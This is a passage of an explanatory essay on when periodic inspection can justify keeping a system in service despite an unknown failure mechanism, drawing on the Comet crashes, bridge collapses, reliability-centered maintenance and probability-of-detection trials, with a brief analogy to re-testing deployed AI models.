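# Periodic inspection as grounds for continued operation when the failure mechanism is unknown

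## What inspection is asked to prove when no life estimate exists

Periodic inspection means examining a machine or structure at set intervals so that the operator can find damage and repair or retire the part before it fails. Airlines, nuclear power stations and bridge authorities rely on it. Normally the operator also has an estimate, from tests or calculation, of how long the part will last. Sometimes no such estimate exists because nobody has identified the failure mechanism, the physical or computational process by which the system fails. The operator may then offer the inspections themselves as the reason to keep running the system. Companies that run AI systems are in nearly the same position when they re-test a model in service but cannot say how or when it will fail.

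Suppose a water company finds a crack in the shaft of a large pump. The designers expected no crack there, the recorded loads do not explain it, and the metallurgist's report is inconclusive. A new shaft will take a year to arrive. Until then, the engineer in charge proposes to keep running the pump and stop it every three months to inspect the crack. This may work, but only if the shaft does not go from its present condition to fracture within three months. The engineer has no evidence about how long that would take and chose the interval to fit the calendar.

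### Three older grounds for keeping a system in service

Engineers have three longer-established grounds for running something that might break, which aviation calls safe life, fail-safe design and damage tolerance. Operators retire a safe-life part at a fixed age, whatever its condition. A fail-safe structure has a second load path that carries the load when one member breaks. A damage-tolerant structure can carry its loads with damage present until inspection finds the damage. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), a slide history of fatigue rules, labels the three safety by retirement, safety by design and safety by inspection. In the 1930s, as Wanhill, Molent and Barter recount, aircraft designers still concentrated on static strength and gave little or no thought to fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

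In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. Its target safe life was 10,000 pressurised flights, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. De Havilland had raised a test section of the cabin to twice its working pressure, and in 1953 it put the same section through pressure cycles until the skin cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 applications of working pressure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that this result seemed at the time to establish the cabin's safety with an ample margin.

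On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba with 35 people aboard. Engineers had completed a scheduled inspection four days earlier, and the maintenance certificate that followed was valid for 75 flying hours, of which 35 remained. Two months before the accident, the fuselage had passed a test at a third above working pressure.

The airline, BOAC, withdrew its Comets and set up a committee to look for possible causes. The committee considered vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faults in the flying controls, fatigue, sudden loss of cabin pressure and engine fire, and thought fire was the most likely cause. A large programme of modifications followed. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister that nobody had established a definite cause but that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".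 The Air Safety Board also admitted that it could not explain the Elba accident, and advised against any special restrictions. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had made 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples, and all 21 people aboard died.

The committee's list very nearly included the cause of the accident near Elba, which was fatigue of the cabin. The list did include fatigue, but the members were thinking mainly of the wing, because cracks had appeared in a prototype's wing under test. It also included loss of cabin pressure, but there they worried about the window panels and accidental damage, and had no reason to suspect the cabin's main structure.

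Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put an entire Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and the rest simulated. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report adds that structures built to the same drawings can differ by at least nine to one in the number of cycles they survive at high stress, and that a single test cannot show where in the range its specimen lies. The losses at 900 and 1,290 flights are well within that spread of the tank result, but not of de Havilland's own test result, since 18,000 divided by nine is 2,000, more than double the life of the Naples aircraft. According to the FAA account, de Havilland had first raised the test section to twice working pressure, which permanently altered the metal at the window corners (cold-working)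 and lengthened its fatigue life. No production Comet had undergone that treatment, so the safe life was wrong for a reason that no ordinary allowance for scatter would have covered.

US regulators responded in 1956 by allowing fail-safe design as an alternative to safe life. Manufacturers liked it because it required no full-scale fatigue test and put no limit on the airplane's permitted life. According to the FAA history, it was the preferred strategy for most transport airplanes certified in the 1960s and 1970s. The FAA's *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies* explains that the approach assumed a broken member would be obvious to anyone giving the area a general look, and that mechanics would repair it soon afterwards. But a Hawker Siddeley 748 lost a wing in 1976, and a Dan-Air Boeing 707 lost a horizontal stabiliser in 1977 to a fatigue crack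 in its rear spar, although both designs counted as fail-safe. TU Delft's *AE1102 Structures Slides 11* attribute such failures to designers not having anticipated every way of failing, and to cracks in many places at once, which make a second load path ineffective.

The rule change of October 1978 made damage tolerance the standard requirement for new designs. Safe life remained only for parts where damage tolerance is impractical. The FAA guidance issued with the rule, *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1978), gives landing gear and engine mounts as examples. For everything else, the manufacturer had to show that the damaged structure could still carry specified loads. It also had to show that damage would take long enough to grow from first detectable to the largest extent the structure could bear for an inspection programme to be practical. The guidance calls detection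 of damage before it becomes dangerous "the ultimate control". *Safety Philosophies* (TU Delft, 2018) notes that scheduled inspection was added to the older methods and did not replace them. The technical community continued to debate when safety could "no longer be effectively maintained" by inspection (Federal Register, 1998).

The engineer with the cracked pump shaft would probably call the plan damage tolerance. It includes inspections, but lacks the crack growth data from which an aircraft manufacturer derives them.

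### Four states of knowledge

How much an inspection can prove depends on what the operator already knows, and there are roughly four conditions to be in.

In the best cases, engineers know the failure mechanism and how fast it proceeds. A fatigue crack in an airplane's skin is the standard example. The crack is a precursor, meaning a detectable change that comes before failure. Tests and analysis give the warning period, the time from when the precursor can first be detected to failure. If the warning period is twelve months, inspecting every four months gives inspectors at least two chances to find the crack with time left to act. Inspection matters a great deal here, but the tests, the stress analysis and the record of similar airplanes also support continued operation.

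In much of a nuclear plant, the precursors of failure are familiar but the rate at which they develop is uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Improvement of Effectiveness of In-Service Inspection in Nuclear Power Plants* lists influences that age a component, including stress, heat, irradiation, corrosion and vibration, and states that nobody can fully predict their combined effect with the accuracy that nuclear safety needs. Inspectors know to look for cracks and corrosion, but they have to learn how fast these develop from operating experience and by comparing successive inspections. They can then only presume that the past rate will continue.

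The pump shaft is a third kind of case, in which someone has seen a sign they cannot explain, as NASA had with cracked turbine blades in the Space Shuttle's main engines. The crack in the shaft may be the start of the failure, it may be harmless, or it may be a by-product of another problem that will break the pump somewhere else. Since nobody knows what loads produced the crack, nobody can say with confidence at what length it becomes dangerous, which makes its measured length hard to use.

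An operator who knows of no precursor to the failure is in the worst position. The officials who returned the Comet to service in March 1954 were in this position. They knew that an aircraft had broken up, but not where they should have looked or what they would have seen if they had examined it the day before. In these circumstances, a clean inspection means that the inspectors found none of the defects they thought to look for.

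From the airplane skin to the Comet cabin, the case for continued operation depends increasingly on inspection because there is less other evidence to support it. When there is no life estimate, growth rate or explanation of the failure, the only remaining argument is that inspections will continue. But planning an inspection requires knowing where to look, how small a defect to detect and how much time there is to find it. These all depend on the missing knowledge, so inspection plans have the least evidence behind them in the cases that depend on them most.

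An unknown failure mechanism is some reason to inspect more often. Frequent inspection catches more kinds of trouble, and a run of measurements that show no crack growth is some evidence that growth is slow. But those measurements cover only the conditions the part has already met, and cracks tend to grow faster as they lengthen. Even with more frequent inspections, the intervals may be too long. The aircraft lost near Elba had flown 40 hours since its last maintenance certificate.

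### Inspecting, testing and monitoring

People who defend continued operation often say that they "check" the system regularly, but "check" can mean three different activities. A useful way to separate them comes from *Application of Reliability and Integrity Management to Plant Components*, an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US nuclear regulator, in which Lawrence, Anselmi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a component's form (the physical thing) from its function (what it does). The form of a centrifugal pump is a motor, a shaft, an impeller and so on, and its function is to raise the pressure of a fluid.

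Inspection examines a component's physical form. For example, someone stops a pump and checks its shaft, by eye or with ultrasound, for damage that has not yet affected how the pump works. A functional test starts the pump and checks whether the pressure rises. Nuclear plants test safety pumps that stand idle until an emergency this way, because only a test or the emergency itself would reveal that an idle pump will not start. Continuous monitoring uses instruments left in place to record vibration, temperature, humidity or leakage while the plant runs.

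The differences matter because a good result from one can be mistaken for a good result from another. Lawrence and colleagues describe failure as the point at which load exceeds capacity, with degradation reducing capacity over time. A functional test shows that capacity exceeds load today, but not by how much, so a badly cracked shaft may pass the test and break later the same day. Inspection is meant to measure the capacity already lost. Monitoring leaves no gaps between observations, but many instruments respond late. Lawrence and colleagues note that a leak detector often identifies a leak after it has begun, whereas conventional inspection of reactor piping aims to prevent leaks altogether. Late detection can be acceptable if a small leak comes well before a dangerous one, but someone has to establish that it does.

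The report also describes two ways a component can fail despite an inspection or monitoring programme. Inspectors may miss or misread the degradation, or they may find it but be unable to act before the component fails. Better instruments help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

### The safety case and five questions for its judge

An operator who wants permission to continue operating normally has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for British nuclear plants, calls for a visible trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. For the pump, the claim would be that the shaft will carry its load until the next stop. The argument would be that the crack grows slowly and that the inspectors will see it grow. The evidence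 would be one measurement and an inconclusive report. A large part of the reason for using this structure is that it makes such a gap in the evidence hard to overlook.

Under the same guide, a safety case should state the limits of its own validity, including any time limit, and identify significant uncertainty, optimism and weakness. A gap in knowledge does not automatically require shutdown. An operator that cannot justify operation for the whole period until the next major review must have an adequate case for the present and a strategy for managing safety until the necessary shutdown date. It must also consider operating restrictions, have a process for handling the uncertainty in the meantime, and carry out any research the case still needs. The operator owns the safety case. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), which announced the guide as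 the replacement for two older ones, describes the aim as returning safety cases to their original purpose of helping operators manage risk, rather than having them written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

Anyone judging a case that rests on periodic inspection, whether a regulator, a board or the engineer's own manager, should ask five questions about it.

1. Does failure give warning? The judge needs evidence that this kind of failure has a precursor. The burst Comet cabin did have one. Algae from the tank water had stained the fracture, which showed that a crack had been there for several pressurisations before it ran. But in March 1954 nobody could have answered the question, since nobody had identified the failure.

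2. Can the inspection see it? Every method has a probability of detection, the chance that it finds a defect of a given kind and size when the defect is there. The pump engineer knows that the inspectors can find the existing crack, because they found it. Whether they would find a second one, under a bearing, is another matter.

3. Is the interval short enough? The inspection interval has to fit inside the warning period and leave time for repair. The Elba aircraft averaged a little under three hours a flight, so its 75-hour certificate covered about 26 flights. If the crack in the cabin was visible for only the last several, a competent inspector looking in exactly the right place could still have arrived too early to see anything.

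4. What ends the permission? There should be a stop condition, a finding written down in advance that ends permission to operate until the operator has remade the case. If the pump engineer does not choose a crack length now, someone will have to choose it in three months' time, with the pump stopped and customers waiting for water.

5. Who acts on findings? An inspector who reports growth to a manager without authority to stop the pump has not protected anyone. ONR expects an operator that discovers a major shortfall during a review to act on it immediately, whether or not the review is complete.

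## Showing that failure gives a detectable warning

The easiest way to see whether a failure gives warning is to graph the part's resistance to failure (the load it could still bear) against its age. For a metal part under repeated loads, the line starts high and slopes gently down. At some age a crack becomes large enough to find, and after that the line falls more steeply. The part breaks when its resistance drops below the load on it. If inspectors could first find the crack at 10,000 hours and the part breaks at 12,000, the warning period is 2,000 hours.

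The start of the warning period depends on the inspection method as well as the part. An ultrasonic probe lengthens the period by detecting cracks too small to see. The end depends on the load. The graph assumes a steady load, but a gust or a pressure surge can break a part that would have carried its ordinary load for years.

### When inspection can replace an age limit

Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, set out when an operator may leave a part in service for as long as it passes inspection, instead of replacing it at a fixed age. Both men worked for United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored the book. They set three conditions:

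1. Inspectors can detect reduced resistance to a specific kind of failure.
2. The operator can define a "potential failure", a state that an explicit task can find and at which mechanics repair or remove the part.
3. The time from that state to actual failure is reasonably consistent from one part to the next.

An airplane tyre meets all three conditions. Mechanics can see the tread, know roughly how much each landing wears away, and can set a minimum depth. A tyre may wear through to its casing before the next inspection if they set the minimum too low, but they discard good rubber if they set it too high.

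The measurement can be crude as long as the rule for acting on it is exact. In one jet engine, a ring of 24 bolts held an air seal inside the turbine, and the bolts sometimes broke. Mechanics turned the fan very slowly and listened at the back of the engine for loose pieces rattling. The engine could stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts, but four or more required an inspection with a borescope (a viewing tube) within 75 hours.

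The engineer with the cracked pump shaft meets the first condition for one crack. The engineer could meet the second today by choosing a crack length, though it would be a guess. The engineer can't meet the third, because judging consistency requires comparing several failures of the same kind, and this shaft has never failed. Anyone who doesn't know the failure mechanism will have this problem. Even with two failures on record, the operator can't be sure they were the same kind, and a typical warning period for two different mechanisms would be meaningless. Nowlan and Heap list failures that are "not clearly understood" among those that this sort of inspection cannot deal with.

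Nowlan and Heap tell operators who are unsure whether an inspection will work to include it in a new maintenance programme. That advice supports inspecting the pump, but it does not justify continued operation. Nowlan and Heap require a redesign where a failure could kill people and no maintenance task reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

### How few parts wear out at a known age

Retiring parts at a fixed age makes sense only if the chance of failure climbs at some identifiable age. United Airlines checked this for a large number of aircraft components by plotting the chance that a component of a given age would fail in the next stretch of service. Only 6% showed a pronounced wear-out age, including the 4% that followed the textbook "bathtub" curve, with many early failures, a long period with few failures and a steep rise at the end. Another 5% became steadily more likely to fail as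 they aged, with no clear point at which to retire them. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone.

Nowlan and Heap explain this by the number of ways a complex item can fail. Each mechanism may have its own typical age at failure, but an engine has dozens of mechanisms, and those ages are spread out. Of 50 newly installed Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 engines, 21 failed within 2,000 hours, at an average age of 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that average.

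The 89% figure undermines the case for an age limit, but it doesn't measure how many components fail without warning. Bearings of one type might fail at any age and still always run rough for a hundred hours first. Whether inspection would do better than an age limit therefore has to be established for each component.

The sample came from one airline, United, and a chemical plant full of corroding pipes might have quite different proportions. United also drew many of these curves while it was lengthening the time between overhauls, to check that reliability wasn't suffering. If mechanics overhaul a component at 5,000 hours, nobody learns how it would have behaved at 8,000, so some of the 89% may have had a wear-out age that the airline never reached. The percentages also count every component equally, however much depends on it. Nowlan and Heap associate the wear-out curves with simple items,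 including tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and every part of the airplane's structure. A pump shaft with a fatigue crack probably belongs with these, so the 89% is weak evidence about the shaft.

### Failures that give no usable warning

On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge, which carried US Route 35 over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed within about a minute, killing 46 people. The bridge hung from chains of steel bars, joined by pins through an eye at each end of each bar. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge* traced the collapse to a crack in one eye, which had grown over the bridge's 40-year life through the combined action of corrosion and stress.

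Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, put the crack's depth at an eighth of an inch, about 3 millimetres. That was enough to start a fracture across the rest of the 16-square-inch cross-section of the lower half of the eye. The local stress was high, and the steel had little toughness, or resistance to the spread of a crack. Once the chain had parted, nothing else could hold the bridge up. Structure magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* quotes the investigators' interim finding that total collapse was then "a certainty", because the towers stood on rocker seats.

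A crack was present before the failure, possibly for years, but it lay inside a joint where nobody could see it. The NTSB concluded that no inspection method then known could have detected it without taking the joint apart, which the West Virginia Department of Transportation calls a practical impossibility. The usable warning period was therefore zero, however slowly the crack grew. Even with better access, inspectors would have needed a method that reliably found cracks shallower than an eighth of an inch. They also had no particular reason to look, because when engineers designed the bridge in 1927, nobody knew that this kind of cracking occurred in such steel in ordinary country air.

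Inspection can also miss a design error, because a structure that was too weak from the start can fail without deteriorating. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) attributes the collapse to the bridge's gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join the members of a truss. The plates that failed were half an inch thick, and investigators said they should have been twice that, according to HeraldNet's *Gusset plates faulted in Minneapolis freeway bridge collapse*. The design firm knew how to calculate the stresses in such plates, but the NTSB concluded that the firm had not done all the necessary calculations for the main trusses.

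Minnesota had given the bridge a routine inspection every year since 1971, although federal standards allowed up to two years between inspections. The NTSB found that these inspections "would not have been expected to detect design errors". US inspectors rate a bridge's condition by comparing it with its condition when new, so a bridge that was too weak when new can still rate well. This one was rated poor for 16 years, but for rust and other defects that had nothing to do with the collapse. Its margin of strength was also shrinking because of added weight, which inspecting the steel would not reveal. The state thickened the deck in 1977 and enlarged the barriers in 1998. On the day of the collapse, a contractor had placed equipment and piles of sand and gravel above the weak plates. The equipment and materials added about 3% to the bridge's weight but, because of their position, supplied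 about 11% of the load in the critical member.

The one visible sign was that several of the plates near the points of failure had bowed along one edge, by roughly half an inch to an inch where investigators could measure them. The bowing appears in photographs from 1999 and 2003. A state bridge engineer reportedly noticed it but believed it dated from construction, and no inspection report mentions it. The NTSB later judged it a symptom of plates that were too weak. Yet the bowing had not changed significantly between the two sets of photographs, so an inspector who measured it every year might well have reported that the plates were stable. The useful response would have been to calculate how much load the plates could carry. The state twice recalculated the bridge's load capacity but left out the gusset plates both times, in line with national guidance.

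It is hard to be very critical of the engineer. After the collapse, Minnesota found bent gusset plates on the DeSoto bridge in St Cloud. A consultant concluded that those bends probably did date from construction in 1957, but the state closed the bridge anyway.

Overload gives no warning because the part is sound until the load arrives. Nowlan and Heap give the example of an engine's fan blades, which can withstand thousands of hours of normal running but may fail if they strike a single goose. A part that survives a peak load may have lost strength permanently, or may deteriorate faster from then on, so an operator should inspect it after a known overload even if no inspection is due. But protection against the overload itself has to come from extra strength or a limit on the load.

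Software can contain a fault that does nothing until a rare input triggers it. Suppose the program that controls the water company's pumps works correctly unless two pressure sensors fail in the same second. The program doesn't wear out, so the day before the sensors fail it is identical to the one engineers installed, and it will pass any test that leaves out this situation. Running the same tests more often wouldn't reveal the fault, although tests with new inputs might. AI models can fail in this way too.

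### Designing the warning in: leak-before-break

Designers can sometimes ensure that a pressurised pipe gives warning of failure by leaking before it bursts. This principle, called leak-before-break, is important in nuclear plants. A crack starts on one surface of the pipe wall and grows through it. If the metal is tough enough, the pipe holds together with a short crack through its wall. Fluid escapes, instruments detect the leak, and the operators shut the plant down before the crack is long enough to burst the pipe, even if nobody has found the crack.

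Suppose the pipe would burst when a crack reached 300 millimetres, but a 100-millimetre crack would already leak at ten times the smallest rate the instruments can detect. The operators would then have at least as long to respond as the crack takes to grow from 100 to 300 millimetres. The Silver Bridge eyebar had no such margin between a detectable crack and one large enough to break it.

The numbers are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and a judge should ask for evidence on each.

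- The bursting length has to hold for the worst load the pipe might meet, such as an earthquake, and for the aged metal and welds actually in the plant.
- The crack has to break through while it is still short. Some corrosion cracks spread around the inside of a pipe and stay shallow, so that much of the circumference is weak before a drop escapes.
- The crack has to leak as much as predicted. Deposits can plug it, and a tightly closed crack lets little through.
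- No sudden surge may burst the pipe before the leak has had time to develop. Water hammer, the shock when moving water stops abruptly, is one such surge.
- The instruments have to work, and operators have to shut down in time when they register a leak.

A crack's shape depends on its cause, so an operator who doesn't know the failure mechanism can't claim leak-before-break merely because the pipe is made of tough steel.

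### Looking for a precursor when the mechanism is unknown

About a year after the Pratt & Whitney JT4 jet engine entered service, it suffered two dangerous, unexpected failures within three months. Engineers traced both to worn notches on the turbine blades, and realised that worn blades would be loose well before they came off. Mechanics began checking for loose blades at short intervals and removed many engines. According to Nowlan and Heap, no more engines failed in service from this cause. Redesigned blades gradually replaced the old ones, and the airline stopped the inspections about three years after the first failures.

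The engineers worked out how the blades failed before they decided what to look for. An operator who does not yet know the failure mechanism has four main places to search.

The most direct evidence of a warning comes from examining the inside of units that have failed or been retired. A failed unit shows what broke, but the failure also causes damage that can be hard to distinguish from its cause. Retired units that never failed are needed for comparison, because wear that is equally common in good and bad units doesn't help predict failure. Airlines get many of these examinations cheaply by looking at undamaged parts when an engine comes in for another repair. For the General Electric CF6-6 engine, the FAA required reports on only two sets of parts before an airline could extend the initial 1,500-hour limit. Two sets can indicate the typical condition of parts in the fleet, but not the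 worst.

A small number of failed units is also weak evidence. If all *n* failed units show the same sign, and *p* is the share of all such failures that happen without it, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. With ten failures, up to 26% could still come without the sign. With two, as in the JT4, the figure is 78%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. The JT4 engineers could act on two because they had a physical explanation that linked the sign to the failure, whereas an operator without one has only the count. Dismantling also shows each unit at a single moment, so it cannot by itself establish how fast the damage grew or whether anyone could have seen it with the machine assembled.

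Instruments on the oldest units can provide some of the evidence, because they record the loads and the order in which changes appear, and ageing should show first on those units. Airlines closely inspect the structures of the airplanes with the most flying time before younger ones reach the same age. Military operators sometimes fly their first few aircraft especially hard for the same purpose. These aircraft are called fleet leaders, and Nowlan and Heap consider the small sample a serious drawback. In one of their illustrations, two nominally identical parts under similar stresses fail at 850 and 1,300 hours. If the longer-lived part were the fleet leader, it would still be working at the age when the other broke. The Comet lost near Naples had made about 400 fewer flights than the one lost near Elba. Sensors also register only what someone chose to measure, and if the old unit never fails,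 its record cannot show what comes before failure. For a design error or a software fault, the age of the unit makes little difference.

A rig test to failure is the only one of the four that lets engineers watch the whole process. They can stop the rig at intervals, inspect the part and note when each sign first appears, which measures the warning period directly. But they have to choose the loads, and if they don't know the mechanism, they may cause a failure that never happens in service and find a precursor to that instead. Comparing the fracture with one from a unit that failed in service is a good check. The specimen may also be unrepresentative, as de Havilland's cold-worked cabin section was. Slow chemical damage is especially hard to reproduce, because a rig that applies 40 years of traffic loads in a few months gives the part only those few months to corrode.

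Other operators' records are easy to search, and they may contain failures that the operator has not had yet. In 1996, eleven years before the I-35W bridge collapsed in Minneapolis, gusset plates failed on a bridge over the Grand River in Ohio. Corrosion caused that failure, but it was still evidence that gusset plates deserved attention. Searching records can also mislead. Minnesota commissioned extra studies of the I-35W bridge because similar bridges in the state had fatigue cracks, and it was still deciding what to do about fatigue when the gusset plates failed. The NTSB knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse from badly designed gusset plates, so a search for that exact failure would have found nothing. Another state would not have learned of the bowed plates from Minnesota's inspection reports either, because the reports did not mention them. Manufacturers' records have a different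 bias. Nowlan and Heap complain that manufacturers tend to "censor" airlines' failure histories by discounting failures they attribute to how an airline used the equipment.

If none of this turns up a precursor, the operator has no basis for saying that inspection will catch the failure in time, and needs some other form of protection. Nowlan and Heap describe a tail-mounted airplane engine whose compressor disks were breaking at a very low age with no detectable warning. The stress on the disk was highest when the pilot first applied take-off thrust, and fell as the disk warmed up. Pilots were therefore told to hold the airplane on its brakes at the end of the runway while applying full thrust. Several disks broke while the airplane was still on the ground, at considerable expense.

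## Measuring what the inspection can find

An operator who knows which precursor to look for also needs to know how often inspectors will find it, which depends mainly on its size. With an ultrasonic probe, inspectors would rarely miss a 20-millimetre crack in the pump shaft and would almost never find a 0.1-millimetre one. At sizes in between, they would find some cracks and miss others of the same size.

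Engineers therefore plot the probability of detection, which is the share of defects of a given size that inspectors find, as a curve against defect size. Suppose the water company's ultrasonic method finds 10% of 1-millimetre cracks, 50% of 2-millimetre cracks, 90% of 4-millimetre cracks and 99% of 8-millimetre cracks. The firm that sells the probe can truthfully advertise that it has found 1-millimetre cracks, but an inspector using it would miss 90% of them.

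After a clean inspection, the pump engineer needs to know how large a crack might still be in the shaft, so the smallest crack anyone has ever found is the wrong number to use. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) describes the aim of a trial as finding "the largest crack the system can miss". There may be no such size, since inspectors in the pump example would still miss about one in eighty of the 8-millimetre cracks. Engineers customarily use the size that inspectors find 90% of the time.

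### Running a trial

To measure the curve, engineers give inspectors specimens, some with cracks of known size and some without, and record what the inspectors find. Each specimen should match the real part in alloy, shape and surface finish. Technicians usually cut a small notch, load the specimen repeatedly until a fatigue crack grows from the notch to the length they want, and then machine the notch away. A notch alone is a poor substitute for a real crack because an instrument may respond to the two quite differently.

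The most useful cracks in a trial are those that inspectors sometimes find and sometimes miss. A crack that everybody finds adds little information, and trials tend to include too many of these because small cracks are hard to make. The Department of Defense describes a good ultrasonic trial as one in which inspectors miss about a third of the defects. It recommends at least 60 cracked sites if the inspector reports only "found" or "not found", or 40 if signal strength can also be recorded. A trial should include at least three times as many sound sites as cracked ones.

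The inspectors must not know which specimens have cracks, or where. They should be a random sample of the people who will do the real inspections, since a trial of the best inspector measures only what that person can do. They should also follow the normal procedure, at normal speed and with normal equipment. Inspectors who see the same specimens too often start to remember them.

The engineers then fit a curve to the results. For "found" or "not found" data, a common choice is

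POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + (*a*₅₀/*a*)ᵏ)

where *a* is the crack size, *a*₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The pump example has an *a*₅₀ of 2 millimetres and a *k* of about 3.2. Software chooses the two values that make the observed pattern of finds and misses most probable. When the instrument gives a signal strength, engineers fit a line of signal against crack size and measure the scatter around it. The probability of detection at a given size is then the chance that the signal exceeds the level at which inspectors report a crack. Each specimen yields more information this way, which is why fewer will do.

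The best estimate of the 90% size, based on a sample of sixty cracks, will be too small about half the time. Engineers allow for this by calculating a larger size, written *a*₉₀/₉₅, with a method that would give a value above the true 90% size in 95 out of 100 similar trials. For the pump, the best estimate is 4 millimetres and *a*₉₀/₉₅ might be 5 millimetres. A trial with more cracks would narrow the gap.

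This figure means that inspectors probably find at least nine out of ten cracks of that size, and may miss the tenth. People easily misread it as a 90% or 95% chance that a shaft which passes is sound.

### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

Sometimes an engineer needs to show only that an inspector can reliably find cracks of one particular size. In the simplest demonstration, the inspector must find all 29 specimens with cracks of that size in a set that also includes sound specimens. If the inspector's true probability of detection were 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and it would be lower for a worse inspector. Because this chance is below 5%, an inspector's success lets the engineer claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. ASTM's *Data Points*, an explanatory series from the standards body, gives the same result using a standard method for binomial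 trials. With 28 cracks, the chance of finding them all would be 0.052, which is just too high. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 46 cracks.

An inspector who truly finds 95% of the cracks has only a 23% chance of passing the test, which is an obvious reason to want retakes. Allowing five attempts, however, would give an inspector whose true rate is just under 90%, and who should fail, about a 21% chance of passing at least once. A judge should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one. The test also needs sound specimens, because otherwise an inspector who declared everything cracked would get a perfect score.

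NASA uses this demonstration for some inspectors, but for most spacecraft parts it lets designers take a crack size from a standard table, on the assumption that most trained inspectors would find cracks of that size at least 90% of the time. Designers then assume that a crack of that size is present in the worst possible place and show that the part would survive with it.

*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the table to a study that C. R. Bishop published in 1973 for the Space Shuttle. The study was large, with 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium specimens and five to seven inspectors for each method, but it included no uncracked specimens, so Bishop could not measure false alarms. The makers had also etched the specimens with chemicals, after which many of the cracks were visible to the naked eye.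 Bishop also grouped together cracks of very different sizes. In the analysis of one inspector, a single group contained cracks from 0.4 to 4.5 millimetres deep, so good results on the easily found cracks could hide poor results on the rest.

Most of Bishop's sizes are too small by modern methods. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) adds that the original analysis contained a key mathematical error and that some other values in the table came from undocumented judgement. It also reports that NASA had used the sizes for half a century without failures, and that they still contain some margin, though less than engineers had believed. That record is much stronger evidence that the spacecraft were safe than that inspectors could find cracks of those sizes, since a part can survive because it never had such a crack.

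### What bridge inspectors find by eye

Most bridge inspection is visual. The US Federal Highway Administration published the first complete study of its reliability in 2001, thirty years after national inspection standards took effect. In the study, reported in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001), 49 state inspectors carried out ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. The inspectors came from 25 states, according to UTRC, a US university transportation research centre. Six tasks were routine inspections, two were in-depth inspections, and two followed the procedures of the inspector's own state. All the inspectors received the same tools, and observers recorded what they did.

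In the routine inspections, inspectors rated the condition of each bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure on the national scale of 0 to 9. Each part received, on average, four or five different ratings from the group. The researchers estimated that 95% of ratings for a part would fall within five neighbouring points. A bridge could therefore appear to improve or deteriorate by two points between inspections simply because a different inspector rated it.

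The in-depth inspections are supposed to find local defects such as cracked welds, but only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified the cracks. When teams examined a concrete deck for delamination, where layers separate below the surface, only 6 of 22 estimated its extent to within five percentage points of the true figure.

The 3.9% figure comes from a few test bridges and is not a probability-of-detection curve, so nobody should apply it to every weld on every bridge. The Federal Highway Administration itself asked for more work on which sizes of defect inspectors can find. Even so, these inspectors knew they were in a study and had observers beside them, which would probably make most people more careful than usual. An operator who proposes to look for fatigue cracks by eye should expect to have to prove that it works.

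The results also varied with factors that few maintenance plans mention. Routine ratings were related to the inspector's eyesight and fear of traffic, and to light and wind. In-depth results were related to comfort with heights and to whether the inspector used a flashlight. When the researchers surveyed the states, only two reported testing their inspectors' vision.

Twenty years later, it emerged that inspectors had missed a much larger defect. The Hernando de Soto bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis on steel arches, and long horizontal beams hold the ends of each arch together. On 11 May 2021 an inspector found a large fracture in one of these beams, and the authorities closed the bridge to traffic for nearly three months. The Arkansas Department of Transportation then found the damage in drone video from May 2019. It dismissed the employee who had carried out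 its 2019 and 2020 inspections without reporting the damage.

A fitted curve normally approaches 100% as the defect gets larger, which assumes that somebody looks at the right place and pays attention. If one inspection in ten skips a beam, the curve for that beam levels off at 90% however wide the fracture becomes. The Department of Defense notes that engineers can fit a curve with such a ceiling, but they have to know that they need one. A trial will not reveal the ceiling if an observer leads inspectors to every specimen. The drone reached the beam and its camera recorded the damage, but nobody acted on the video for two years. A trial of drone inspection therefore has to include the people or software that examine the pictures.

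### Why a second look may add little

Two inspections that each miss 10% of cracks will together miss as few as 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) only if the second is no more likely to miss the cracks that the first missed than it is to miss the others.

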